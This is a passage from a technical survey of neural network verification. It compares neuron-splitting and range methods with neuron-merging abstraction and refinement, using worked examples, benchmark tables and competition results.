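This argument supports a stronger rule than the one Elboher and colleagues use. Since m's weighted sum is at least as large as either original sum, m is active whenever a or b is active. A counterexample in the refined network must therefore have both neurons inactive. The stronger rule would exclude three of the four combinations of active and inactive neurons, while the published rule excludes one.

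Ruling out violations with the merged neuron inactive, however, does not rule them out with the original neurons inactive. In the three-neuron example, merging v₁ and v₃ gives ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂). At (1, 0.7), both original neurons are inactive, with weighted sums of −0.4 and −0.1, but the merged neuron is active, with a sum of 0.6, so checking the merged neuron's inactive case does not cover this input. For dec neurons, whose merged value is lower than the originals, the roles of active and inactive are reversed.

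### When a stored branch remains valid

A branch usually fixes several neurons, not just the merged one. Before using a stored branch, the verifier has to check that the corresponding branch in the refined network is similar enough. Besides the rule for the merged neuron, Elboher and colleagues set two conditions:

- The branches must fix the same neurons in the same states in all earlier layers and in the rest of the merged neuron's layer. Both networks compute identical values for these neurons.
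- In later layers, the branches must fix every inc neuron as active and every dec neuron as inactive.

The condition on later layers is needed because merging can raise the values of inc neurons there and lower those of dec neurons. An inc neuron that is active in the refined network is therefore also active in the abstract one, but an inactive inc neuron may become active.

The proof requires this condition only for the later neurons that the stored branch fixes. As published, the condition covers all later neurons, which makes it hard to meet after a merge in an early layer. After a merge in the last hidden layer, there are no later ReLUs to check.

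The theorem also requires refinement to undo merges in reverse order, so AR⁴, the tool by Elboher and colleagues, always splits the most recently merged neuron. A spurious counterexample triggers refinement but no longer influences which neuron to restore. AR⁴ gives up this guidance so that it can reuse earlier work. When AR⁴ refines the network several times, it also rewrites the stored rules to refer to the restored neurons.

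### What residual reasoning saved

Elboher and colleagues compared AR⁴ with their 2020 tool on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a two-hour limit per query. They counted a query as a tie if the two tools finished within five seconds of each other.

| | With residual reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, 900 robustness queries | 95 | 116 |
| Timeouts, 180 safety queries | 7 | 9 |
| Faster, all queries | 188 | 119 |
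| Solved by this tool only | 28 | 5 |
| Average states visited in the search tree | 5.634 | 7.178 |

The tool avoided 23 of 125 timeouts, but neither version was faster on most queries. The search trees were already small, so a 21.5% reduction saved only about one and a half states per query. The extra bookkeeping took an average of 82 of the 885 seconds, which probably explains many of the queries on which AR⁴ was slower. AR⁴ also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas testing works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

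Residual reasoning and testing are hard to combine, because an attack that finds a spurious counterexample doesn't rule out any branches. CLEVEREST's full version called the verifier only once per query on the 90 ACAS Xu properties, so residual reasoning would have had no earlier search to reuse. Residual reasoning is more useful when attacks fail and the verifier has to find the spurious counterexamples itself.

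### Reusing conflicts on a fixed network

Reuse is simpler when the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that cannot occur in a counterexample. A conflict from one query remains valid for a second if the second query's input region and set of violating outputs lie within those of the first. The neurons compute the same values for a given input in both queries, so reuse requires no conditions on earlier or later layers.

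At each node of the search tree, the extended version of Marabou passes the neurons' known states and the stored conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The solver can reject the branch or deduce the states of more neurons.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on three tasks that involve many related queries:

- To find the largest radius at which a digit classifier is robust, a search tries different radii. Conflicts carry over from larger radii to smaller ones, but not the other way. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of inputs solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
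- In 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the verifier halved the input region whenever it ran out of time, and each half inherited the conflicts. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
- In a search for explanations of traffic sign predictions, similar to that of Bassan and colleagues, only 70 of 1,000 inputs produced reusable conflicts. On these, the average explanation shrank from 848.52 to 844.21 features.

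In the docking queries, the verifier recorded an average of only 7.9 conflicts, which led to an average of 1.7 rejected branches or deductions. A few rejections can be enough because rejecting a branch near the top of the tree removes every case below it. The recorded conflicts may also include neurons that played no part in the contradiction, and leaving those neurons out could let the conflicts exclude more cases.

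These results don't apply directly to network refinement, where each round changes the network. But they could help within a round if the verifier splits the input region of an abstract network. Reusing results between rounds still requires a rule that connects merged neurons to the restored ones, as in residual reasoning.

Elsaleh and colleagues also describe IVAN and I-IVAN, two tools that reuse successful case splits when a network changes. Such tools can start from the final cases of an earlier search tree and prove each one again for the new network. Proving a case again takes more work than skipping it, but it doesn't depend on the old proof remaining valid. This approach could reuse searches between refinement rounds without the strict conditions of residual reasoning, if the verifier can translate splits on merged neurons into splits on the restored ones.

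## Methods that fit neither family cleanly

Range refinement keeps the whole network, while network refinement starts from a smaller one. Some methods don't fit cleanly into either family. For example, a method may keep every neuron but still verify an abstract network. It is therefore unclear whether there are really two kinds of refinement.

### Boxes around the sigmoid

The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the field back to a "seminal contribution", Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their networks have one hidden layer and use the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Solvers for linear constraints cannot handle this function, so Pulina and Tacchella cover the curve with boxes.

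Pulina and Tacchella divide the z-axis into intervals of width p. Within each one, the neuron may output any value from the sigmoid's value at the left end to p/4 above it. This range is wide enough because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, reached at z = 0, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over the interval. If p = 0.5, for example, an input between 0 and 0.5 may give any output between 0.5 and 0.625. A single box covers each flat end of the curve.

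Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, uses a solver to search for an input at which the abstract network leaves its permitted output range. If the counterexample is spurious, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and tries again. This shrinks the boxes of every neuron along the whole curve, regardless of where the counterexample was. They write that refinement is "not guided by the counterexample, but just caused by it", and call their method counterexample-triggered.

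They tested it on a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm along one axis from its six joint angles. The prediction was supposed to stay within 0.35 metres of the centre. NeVer found real violations of this limit and of looser ones up to 0.55 metres. It proved a limit of 0.575 metres in about six seconds, after 11 rounds that reduced p from 0.5 to about 0.19.

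A limit of 0.65 metres needed no refinement. For this limit, Pulina and Tacchella also tried starting with narrower boxes.

| Box width p | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 s |

The narrowest boxes took almost 27 hours to prove what the widest had proved in a fraction of a second.

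NeVer can also use spurious counterexamples to retrain the network. It adds each one to the training data, together with the current network's output for it, and trains again. With retraining, it proved a limit of 0.45 metres after three rounds. This proof applies to the retrained network, so the improvement does not come from refinement alone.

### A smaller network with interval weights

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges neurons in the same layer, as Elboher and colleagues do, but gives each merged connection an interval of possible weights. The abstract network can produce any output that some choice of weights from these intervals gives. The range of these outputs bounds the original network's output from above and below, so the neurons do not need inc and dec labels.

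Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal connect two groups of neurons by taking the smallest and largest weights between them and multiplying both by the number of neurons in the first group. In their example, the weights between two pairs of neurons are 7, 10, 8 and 11, so the merged connection has the interval [14, 22].

The multiplication is needed because one merged neuron must replace the contributions of several. Suppose two neurons have values 1 and 3 and outgoing weights 2 and 5, so they contribute 2 + 15 = 17 to the next layer. The merged neuron can take any value between 1 and 3, including their average, 2. At that value, contributing 17 requires a weight of 8.5, which lies within 2 × [2, 5] = [4, 10]. The soundness proof applies this argument to every layer.

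Merging neurons with interval weights can produce a looser abstraction than the method of Elboher and colleagues does. In the three-neuron example, where the true maximum output is 25, merging all three neurons gives incoming weights [1, 4] and [−3, −1] and an outgoing weight of 3 × [3, 5] = [9, 15]. The abstract network's output can reach 15 × 4 = 60, compared with 48 under their method.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compute the output range with mixed-integer linear programming, using binary variables for the states of the ReLUs. On an ACAS Xu network, the solver did not finish without abstraction. They then tried abstractions with 2 to 32 abstract neurons, using 30 random groupings for each size. More neurons gave tighter ranges but took longer. At the smallest size, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping.

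Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's method has no refinement loop, and they leave the search for better groupings to future work. The solver returns an input along with the maximum, so a verifier could check that input on the original network and split a group if the counterexample is spurious.

### Adding constraints at a counterexample

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) refines its approximation of sigmoids only where a counterexample shows an error. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes the method as a chapter.

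The method verifies robustness to changes such as fog or shearing. A generative network produces altered versions of an image from a few numbers, and the verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer for all settings of those numbers within a radius δ of zero. The generative network ends in one sigmoid per output value, so it has 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Wu and colleagues describe a network as a tuple M = ⟨V, X, Y, φ_aff, φ_ρ⟩. V contains a variable for every value in the network, and X and Y are the input and output variables. The formulas φ_aff describe the weighted sums and φ_ρ the activation functions. They define M′ = ⟨V′, X, Y, φ′_aff, φ′_ρ⟩ as a sound abstraction of M for a property Φ if

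- V′ contains every variable in V, and
- whenever Φ holds for M′, it also holds for M.

An abstraction may therefore add variables but not remove any, which excludes ordinary merging. Soundness applies only to the property being verified, so M′ need not allow every behaviour of M. For example, DeepSRGR's tightened ranges would qualify, although they omit inputs that an earlier round ruled out. Taken literally, the definition accepts an unrelated M′ if Φ is true of M. The method avoids this because it adds only constraints that the real network satisfies.

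Refinement works as follows:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two lines and run Marabou, which handles the ReLUs exactly.
2. If Marabou finds a violation, take the input p and output q that it assigned to each sigmoid. If q = σ(p) for all of them, the counterexample is real.
3. Wherever q is too high, add an upper bound that passes through the correct point, (p, σ(p)). Wherever q is too low, add a lower bound through that point.
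4. Run Marabou again with the old and new constraints together.

Each new bound consists of two line segments that meet at p. For example, suppose a sigmoid's input lies in [−2, 2], its upper line is 0.7 + 0.1z, and the counterexample has input 0 and output 0.7, where the correct output is 0.5. A valid new upper bound is 0.5 + 0.19z for negative z and 0.5 + 0.25z for positive z. A single line through (0, 0.5) cannot be a valid upper bound, because it would need a slope of at least 0.25 to stay above the curve just to the right of 0, but no more than about 0.19 to stay above it at −2.

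Wu and colleagues prove that the refined abstraction excludes the counterexample, meaning the full set of values that Marabou returned. Marabou can still return the same input with other values. In the example, the new bound prevents outputs above 0.5 at z = 0, but the lower line may still allow 0.3, so ruling out the input itself may take another round of refinement.

The bends in the new bounds give Marabou more cases to consider, so Wu and colleagues add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round. They also tried starting with a fine piecewise-linear approximation of every sigmoid, but this was much slower. Pulina and Tacchella had the same experience with narrow boxes.

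A 2022 evaluation measured the largest radius that could be proven for 100 images on each of ten combinations of generative network and classifier. Refinement raised the average radius in all ten, by roughly 5% to 13% over Marabou with the initial lines. Marabou with those lines had already improved on DeepPoly alone by about 25% to 41%, so handling the ReLUs exactly contributed more than refining the sigmoids. Queries at the largest proven radius took 2 to 18 times as long with refinement, though the radii were also larger.

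Refinement helped more on four classifiers with sigmoid activations. Starting from PRIMA's constraints, it raised the number of proofs from 230 to 299. More than half of this gain came from a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, where proofs rose from 57 to 96 and the average time rose from 136 to 324 seconds.

### The argument for a single kind of refinement

Since this method refines a network simply by adding constraints, perhaps all refinement does the same. The argument runs as follows:

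1. Every over-approximation is a set of constraints on neuron values.
2. Refinement adds constraints.
3. Tightening a neuron range and splitting an abstract neuron are therefore the same operation.

The claim about over-approximations is clearly true of neuron ranges and linear relaxations, but it seems false of merging, because a merged neuron does not exist in the original network. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal note that there is "no straightforward relation" between the states of the two networks.

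However, we can translate the abstract network produced by Elboher and colleagues' merging into constraints on the original neurons. In the three-neuron example, the merged neuron ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) is at least as large as v₁, v₂ and v₃ for every input in the region. If we keep all three as variables but require only that each is at most ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), the output 5v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃ can reach 48, as in the merged network. A merged neuron therefore acts as an input-dependent bound on the original neurons.

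In this form, range refinement and network refinement can give the same result. Splitting off v₁, which restores v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), lowers the maximum to 33, as does adding the range v₁ ≤ 1. But this translation brings back all the neurons that merging was meant to remove. The merged network has no v₁ to tighten, and the merged neuron's range is already exact.

Refinement adds constraints in Wu and colleagues' method, but other methods replace old constraints with new ones that may be looser in places. Pulina and Tacchella's first refinement step, which reduces p from 0.5 to about 0.4545, is a counterexample to their statement that smaller boxes always lie inside larger ones. For the input 0.46, the permitted outputs change from [0.5, 0.625] to about [0.612, 0.725]. Both intervals contain the real output, 0.613, but the new one has a higher upper limit.

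DeepPoly can loosen in a similar way when it switches a neuron's lower line, and so can a merged network when the verifier splits its neurons in the wrong order. A verifier could prevent this by keeping the old constraints. This adds a few inequalities per neuron for a box or a line, but for an abstract network it means verifying the old and new networks together, which makes each query much larger. Case splitting on a neuron adds a different constraint in each case, and neither constraint holds for the whole region.

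The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. Both kinds of refinement would then reduce the behaviours that an approximation allows, but different operations can do that.

### Three proposed differences

The two kinds of refinement can differ in whether they change the number of neurons, what solves the refined problem, and whether the abstraction depends on the input region, but none of these differences holds in every case.

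Network refinement normally adds neurons to the query, while range refinement does not. But Wu and colleagues show that their new bounds can be encoded as leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant instead of replacing them with zero. The same refinement step would then add neurons, so classifying it by whether it adds neurons would make the result depend on the encoding.

The solver is an even less reliable way to tell the two families apart. Marabou solves both the merged networks of Elboher and colleagues and the refined sigmoid constraints. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal adapted their mixed-integer encoding from one for ordinary networks, and they expect that Reluplex could also handle interval weights.

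Dependence on the input region seems a more promising way to separate the two families, but both have exceptions. Neuron ranges generally hold only for a given region, while the merging of Elboher and colleagues works for all non-negative inputs. However, Pulina and Tacchella's method, which keeps all the neurons, uses the same boxes for every region. Freeze and the convolutional abstraction of Ostrovsky and colleagues remove neurons using ranges computed for a given region.

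Merging neurons with interval weights can fit either family. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compute the weights without using the input region, but their solver needs a bound on neuron values that depends on that region. *Abstract Neural Networks* extends the method to activation functions with negative outputs by adding a constant that makes the outputs non-negative, then correcting for it in the next layer. A constant of 1 works for tanh on any input, but leaky ReLU has no lowest output, so its constant has to come from a bound over the input region.

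### What the refinement step restores

A more reliable criterion is whether the approximation keeps every original neuron and the weighted sum that feeds it. If it does, the error comes from the values the approximation allows, and narrowing them is range refinement. This includes narrowing a neuron's possible outputs for a particular input, even if its overall range stays the same. If the approximation has merged neurons, removed them or cut them off from their inputs, restoring them is network refinement.

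| Method | Original neurons and sums | Refinement step | Abstraction depends on region | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulina and Tacchella | Kept | Shrinks all boxes | No | Range |
| Wu and colleagues | Kept | Adds bounds at the counterexample | Yes | Range |
| Neuron splitting | Kept | Fixes the sign of a neuron's input | Yes | Range |
| Elboher and colleagues | Merged | Splits off a neuron | No | Network |
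| Freeze | Removed | Restores a neuron | Yes | Network |
| Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal | Merged | None | Only through the solver's limit | Network abstraction without refinement |

This criterion also separates the two ways of reaching 33 in the translated example. Adding v₁ ≤ 1 is range refinement, because it only limits the neuron's value. Restoring v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) is network refinement, because it reconnects the neuron to its inputs. Both give the same maximum here, but the equation restricts v₁ more. At (0.5, 0), it requires v₁ = 0.5, while the range still allows v₁ = 1.

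The criterion applies to refinement steps rather than whole tools. In the method of Elboher and colleagues, for example, Marabou refines neuron ranges within each query, and the outer loop refines the abstract network between queries.

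## Cost and accuracy of the two families compared

Splitting a neuron produces two verification problems, each easier than the original, so range refinement by splitting takes many quick steps. Network refinement takes fewer but slower steps, because restoring a merged neuron leaves a single problem that is harder than the one before.

### What a refinement step costs

| Step | Work in one step | Largest number of steps |
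|---|---|---|
| Splitting one of k unstable neurons | Two bounding passes | 2ᵏ − 1 |
| One round of DeepSRGR against one rival class | Two linear programs per input and unstable neuron | Preset, normally 5 |
| Restoring one merged neuron in an ACAS Xu network | One complete verification | 1,176 |

A bounding pass computes a linear bound on the output for one case, in time roughly proportional to the number of weights, like an ordinary evaluation of the network. The cases are independent, so a GPU can bound thousands at once. In the tests by Li and colleagues, BaBSR averaged 63,474 branches in 40.66 seconds on the Base network, or about 1,600 per second. At that speed, checking 2³⁰ final cases would take about eight days, and each additional unstable neuron would double the time, so neuron splitting is practical only when the bounds are tight enough to settle most cases early.

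For a digit image with 784 inputs and 987 unstable neurons, one round of DeepSRGR requires 3,542 linear programs. Five rounds against each of the nine rival digits require up to 159,390. Each program can be solved in polynomial time, so the total time does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. But a linear program takes much longer than a bounding pass, and the usual solvers run on CPUs.

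In network refinement, each round calls a complete verifier, which splits neurons itself and can take exponential time, so the time for a round already includes range refinement. For an ACAS Xu network, classifying the neurons can turn 300 hidden neurons into 1,200, and full merging then leaves at most 24. The coarsest network therefore has at most 2²⁴ (about 17 million) combinations of active and inactive neurons, compared with 2³⁰⁰ for the original. Adding one neuron per round to get from 24 back to 1,200 takes the 1,176 steps in the table.

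The copies that classification creates can make the last rounds harder than verifying the original network. Copies of the same neuron have different labels, so merging can never recombine them. Once refinement has restored the whole network, each original neuron may be represented by up to four copies that compute the same value. These copies are always active or inactive together, but a verifier that does not use this fact may split each of them separately.

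Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ReluSplitter, a benchmark generator that rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which some stable neurons have become unstable. This makes the same property harder to prove.

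### What a step guarantees

| Method | Can a step loosen the approximation? | Is the counterexample sure to go? | Does the method always end with an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron splitting | Not if each case keeps the earlier bound | No | Yes |
| DeepSRGR | Yes, when a lower line switches | No | No |
| Elboher and colleagues | Yes, if it undoes merges in the wrong order | No | Yes |
| Ostrovsky and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
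| *Abstraction and Refinement* | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes unlimited time and, for network refinement, a complete underlying verifier. The entry for neuron splitting depends on whether the verifier keeps earlier bounds. A split can produce a looser bound than the earlier one, but the earlier bound still holds in both cases of the split, so the verifier can keep whichever is tighter.

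*Abstraction and Refinement* has the strongest guarantees in the table, but they give little indication of how close the method is to a proof. The refined network excludes the counterexample that the verifier returned, though an input right next to it may still violate the property. Excluding even one counterexample may also require restoring many neurons, which makes the next query harder.

The steps also differ in how much of the input region they improve. Restoring a neuron makes the approximation more exact for every input. Splitting a neuron removes its error from both cases, but errors in other neurons remain in each, and the verifier may have to remove them twice. DeepSRGR's ranges hold only for the suspect region of one rival class.

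If time runs out, branch and bound leaves a list of cases in which the property holds, and DeepSRGR leaves a smaller region that could contain a violation. Network refinement leaves a more exact abstract network and a series of spurious counterexamples, neither of which proves the property for any part of the region.

### Each example under the other method

A range method needs no refinement to find the maximum output of the three-neuron example for merging, where the output is 5v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃ and the inputs are between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the three neurons by 1, 4 and 2, so the output is at most 5 + 12 + 8 = 25. This bound is exact because all three neurons reach their maximum at the same input, (1, 0).

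Merging all three neurons gives a maximum output of 48, and splitting off any one of them still leaves a maximum of at least 30. To prove that the output never exceeds 25, network refinement therefore has to restore the full network, which takes three queries.

Merging is also possible in the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), because both neurons raise the output. Neuron splitting proved that this output stays below 2.5 with three final cases, and DeepSRGR's method needed one round. Since the inputs can be negative, merging first needs one of the corrections that Manino and colleagues describe:

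- With an extra layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input, the merged network is 2·ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|), which reaches 4. The extra layer also adds four unstable neurons.
- With both inputs shifted up by 1, the merged network reaches 8.

Neither is enough to prove the limit of 2.5. Refinement has to separate the two neurons again, and the complete verifier must then prove the property on the restored network.

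In DeepSRGR's robustness example, merging is impossible. The property is y₂ − y₁ > 0, so it is violated when y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0. Raising y₁ raises this difference and raising y₂ lowers it, so the two neurons have different labels. The first abstract network is therefore the full network, and the refinement loop contributes nothing. A complete verifier must still prove the true margin of 0.5 on the full network, for which one neuron split is enough.

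Freezing does not help here either, because replacing y₁ with its upper bound of 2, or y₂ with its lower bound of 0.5, lets y₁ − y₂ reach 1.5. The proof cannot succeed until both neurons are restored.

A different network shows how merging can help. Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let

- p = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),
- q = ReLU(1 − x₁),
- r = ReLU(x₁).

The output p + q + 2r has a true maximum of 2, and we want to prove that it stays below 2.2. Only p is unstable. Its upper line is 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so the relaxation bounds the output by 2 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This bound reaches 2.5 at (1, 0), so the proof fails until the verifier splits p.

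The neurons p and q have the most similar incoming weights, so a method that starts with the most similar pair merges them first. The result is 2·ReLU(1 − x₁), whose input is never negative, so the merge removes the only unstable neuron. The output becomes 2(1 − x₁) + 2x₁ = 2 for every input, which proves the property without any splits. But if the method also merged r, the output would become 4·ReLU(1 + x₁) and reach 8.

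| Example | True maximum and limit | Range refinement | Network refinement by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃ | 25, limit 25 | None needed | Full network at the third query |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2, limit 2.5 | Three final cases, or one round | Full network at the second query |
| y₁ − y₂ | −0.5, limit 0 | Two final cases, or one round | Full network at the first query |
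| p + q + 2r | 2, limit 2.2 | Two final cases | None needed if only p and q merge |

### Experiments on the same queries

*Abstraction and Refinement* comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests Marabou and Planet, which answer a query by splitting neurons into active and inactive cases and trying combinations of them. Each tool runs on the full network and inside NARv's refinement loop, so the experiment compares splitting neurons in the original network with splitting them in a series of abstract ones.

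The 2022 results below are for a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons and a photograph classifier with 600. Each radius had 25 digit queries and 12 photograph queries. A query that reached the ten-hour limit counts as 36,000 seconds in the averages.

| Network and radius | Marabou alone: solved, time | Marabou with NARv: solved, time | Planet alone: solved, time | Planet with NARv: solved, time |
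|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.03 | 22, 7,085 s | 25, 972 s | 25, 1,182 s | 25, 260 s |
| Digits, 0.04 | 15, 17,063 s | 25, 2,458 s | 25, 1,143 s | 25, 454 s |
| Photographs, 0.001 | 12, 8,824 s | 12, 1,582 s | 1, 34,642 s | 8, 12,682 s |
| Photographs, 0.002 | 4, 28,516 s | 8, 12,545 s | 0, 36,000 s | 7, 19,097 s |
| Photographs, 0.004 | 0, 36,000 s | 7, 15,201 s | 0, 36,000 s | 3, 21,187 s |

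Abstraction saved time in every row, by 41% to 86%. So on these networks, splitting neurons in a smaller network was faster than splitting them in the original, even though NARv sometimes had to verify several abstract networks.

However, a stronger range method than the baseline existed at the time. α-β-CROWN won the neural network verification competition from 2021 to 2025, according to its developers' presentation of *Clip-and-Verify*. *Abstraction and Refinement* justifies using Marabou as the baseline by calling it the most efficient of the 13 tools in the 2021 competition, based on one table of that year's results. The other tests of merging used Marabou or an earlier merging tool as their baseline, so they do not show whether merging would beat branch and bound on a GPU.

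*Abstraction and Refinement* also leaves out DeepPoly, DeepSRGR and similar methods. It describes them as orthogonal to network refinement and leaves combining the two approaches to future work. The digit network came from the 2021 competition, so it would have suited a test of both families on the same queries.

Results from separate papers cannot fill this gap, because most tests of merging use ACAS Xu and most tests of neuron splitting use images. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, which makes input splitting effective, while a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs. A radius of 0.02 is also not comparable between an aircraft's speed and a pixel's brightness. The number of queries solved depends on the time limit, which ranged from minutes to 20 hours, and on whether the verifier ran on a CPU or a GPU.

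Even comparisons on the same ACAS Xu networks can be misleading. The best input-splitting method of Bunel and colleagues settled 98.4% of 188 properties within an hour each, while Elboher and colleagues solved 58 of 90 queries with a limit of 20 hours. These results don't establish that input splitting is better, because the two sets of queries differ, and a few hard properties checked on all 45 networks can make up most of the smaller set.

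### What the leading verifiers use

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and the best tool on each benchmark receives a scaled score of 100. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

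The table shows the top six tools of 2026 and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth. The method descriptions come from the teams.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | How it refines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Branch and bound on a GPU, with extra constraints |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Branch and bound on a GPU, with several kinds of bounds |
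| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Input splits on small networks, neuron splits on large ReLU networks |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | Case search that learns from conflicts |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | Tighter approximations, then exact analysis |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | Input and neuron splits, and a shrinking set of unsafe inputs |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | None |

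Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions merging neurons into a smaller network. CORA's method resembles DeepSRGR in repeatedly enclosing the inputs that could violate the property, but it also splits inputs and neurons.

SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much refinement matters. It runs an attack, then computes bounds once using the same CROWN methods as α-β-CROWN, but never splits a case. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α-β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The lack of splitting explains only part of the difference in proofs, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and recorded results on only 17 benchmarks.

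High-scoring tools did not always give reliable answers. NeuralSAT came fourth despite giving 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α-β-CROWN gave only one such answer.

The benchmark networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, because some queries on the largest network change only a single pixel. Timeouts on six image classifiers trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove are a better measure of what remains hard. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α-β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, and on more than 14% of those for one of the six networks.

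The competition also does not show how a merging tool would perform, because none took part. It would suit such a tool poorly, since each ACAS Xu query has a limit of 116 seconds, while the median time with abstraction in the 2020 tests on two properties was 1,045 seconds. Many benchmarks also use convolutional networks or transformers, whereas NARv and the tool of Elboher and colleagues handle fully connected ReLU networks.

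A verifier that solves few queries overall can still be useful if it solves some that others cannot. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured how much each verifier adds to a collection of others and found that the best ones complement each other. On fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other did not. The same measure could show whether merging adds anything to α-β-CROWN.

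### Whether the families combine

Marabou and Planet split neurons within each query, so every network-refinement tool that calls them already combines the two families. The gains measured over Marabou and Planet alone therefore come from this combination. Bassan and colleagues measured a similar gain in their search for explanations.

Tighter neuron ranges can help verification without making the abstract network more useful. CEGARETTE solved more queries with them, but part of this gain comes from range analysis alone, because its raised limit succeeds only when the range of the original output already proves the property.

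With plain interval arithmetic, merging cannot make a proof succeed that would fail on the original network:

1. Merging inc neurons keeps the larger incoming weights. Since the incoming values are not negative, the merged neuron's upper bound is at least as high as that of either original.
2. Merging dec neurons keeps the smaller weights, so the merged neuron's lower bound is at least as low as that of either original.
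3. The upper bound on the output depends only on the upper bounds of inc neurons and the lower bounds of dec neurons. Both changes raise it or leave it the same.

In the example with p, q and r, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 both before and after the merge. The bound from linear relaxation can tighten, in this case from 2.5 to 2, because merging can turn an unstable neuron into a stable one. It is not yet known whether this happens often in trained networks.

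On a GPU, a smaller network would probably help only if merging neurons reduced the number of cases. A GPU computes the neurons of a layer in parallel, so reducing a layer from 50 neurons to 4 may hardly shorten a bounding pass.

A combined method would also have to decide which approximation to refine. If the verifier computes linear bounds on an abstract network, a failed proof can come from the merged neurons or from the relaxation of their ReLUs. The corner rule of Li and colleagues provides an input x* without a call to a complete verifier, and evaluating both networks at x* can locate the error:

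- If the original network violates the property at x*, the counterexample is real.
- If only the abstract network violates it, the merging is too coarse there, and the method should restore a neuron.
- If neither network violates it, the relaxation is too loose, and the method should split a neuron.

For instance, with p, q and r all merged, the abstract network outputs 8 at (1, 0) and the original outputs 2, so the method should restore a neuron. On the original network, the relaxation allows 2.5 at the same input although the network outputs 2, so the method should split p. The method would let a verifier switch between the two kinds of refinement within one search, but it is still a proposal without experimental support.

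A simpler combination is to try a fast range method first and build an abstract network only if that fails. *Abstraction and Refinement* suggests this for easy queries, where NARv can be slower than Marabou alone. The three-neuron example would then need only one interval calculation.

More evidence supports combining different range methods. The α-β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which tightens ranges during branch and bound, for the 2025 competition. The team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the method can reduce both problem size and running time by over 50% on networks used to prove that a controlled system is stable. Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups in both Marabou and α-β-CROWN from lookahead branching, which tries out possible splits before choosing one. Merging tools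 that use Marabou could adopt lookahead branching without changing how they abstract the network.
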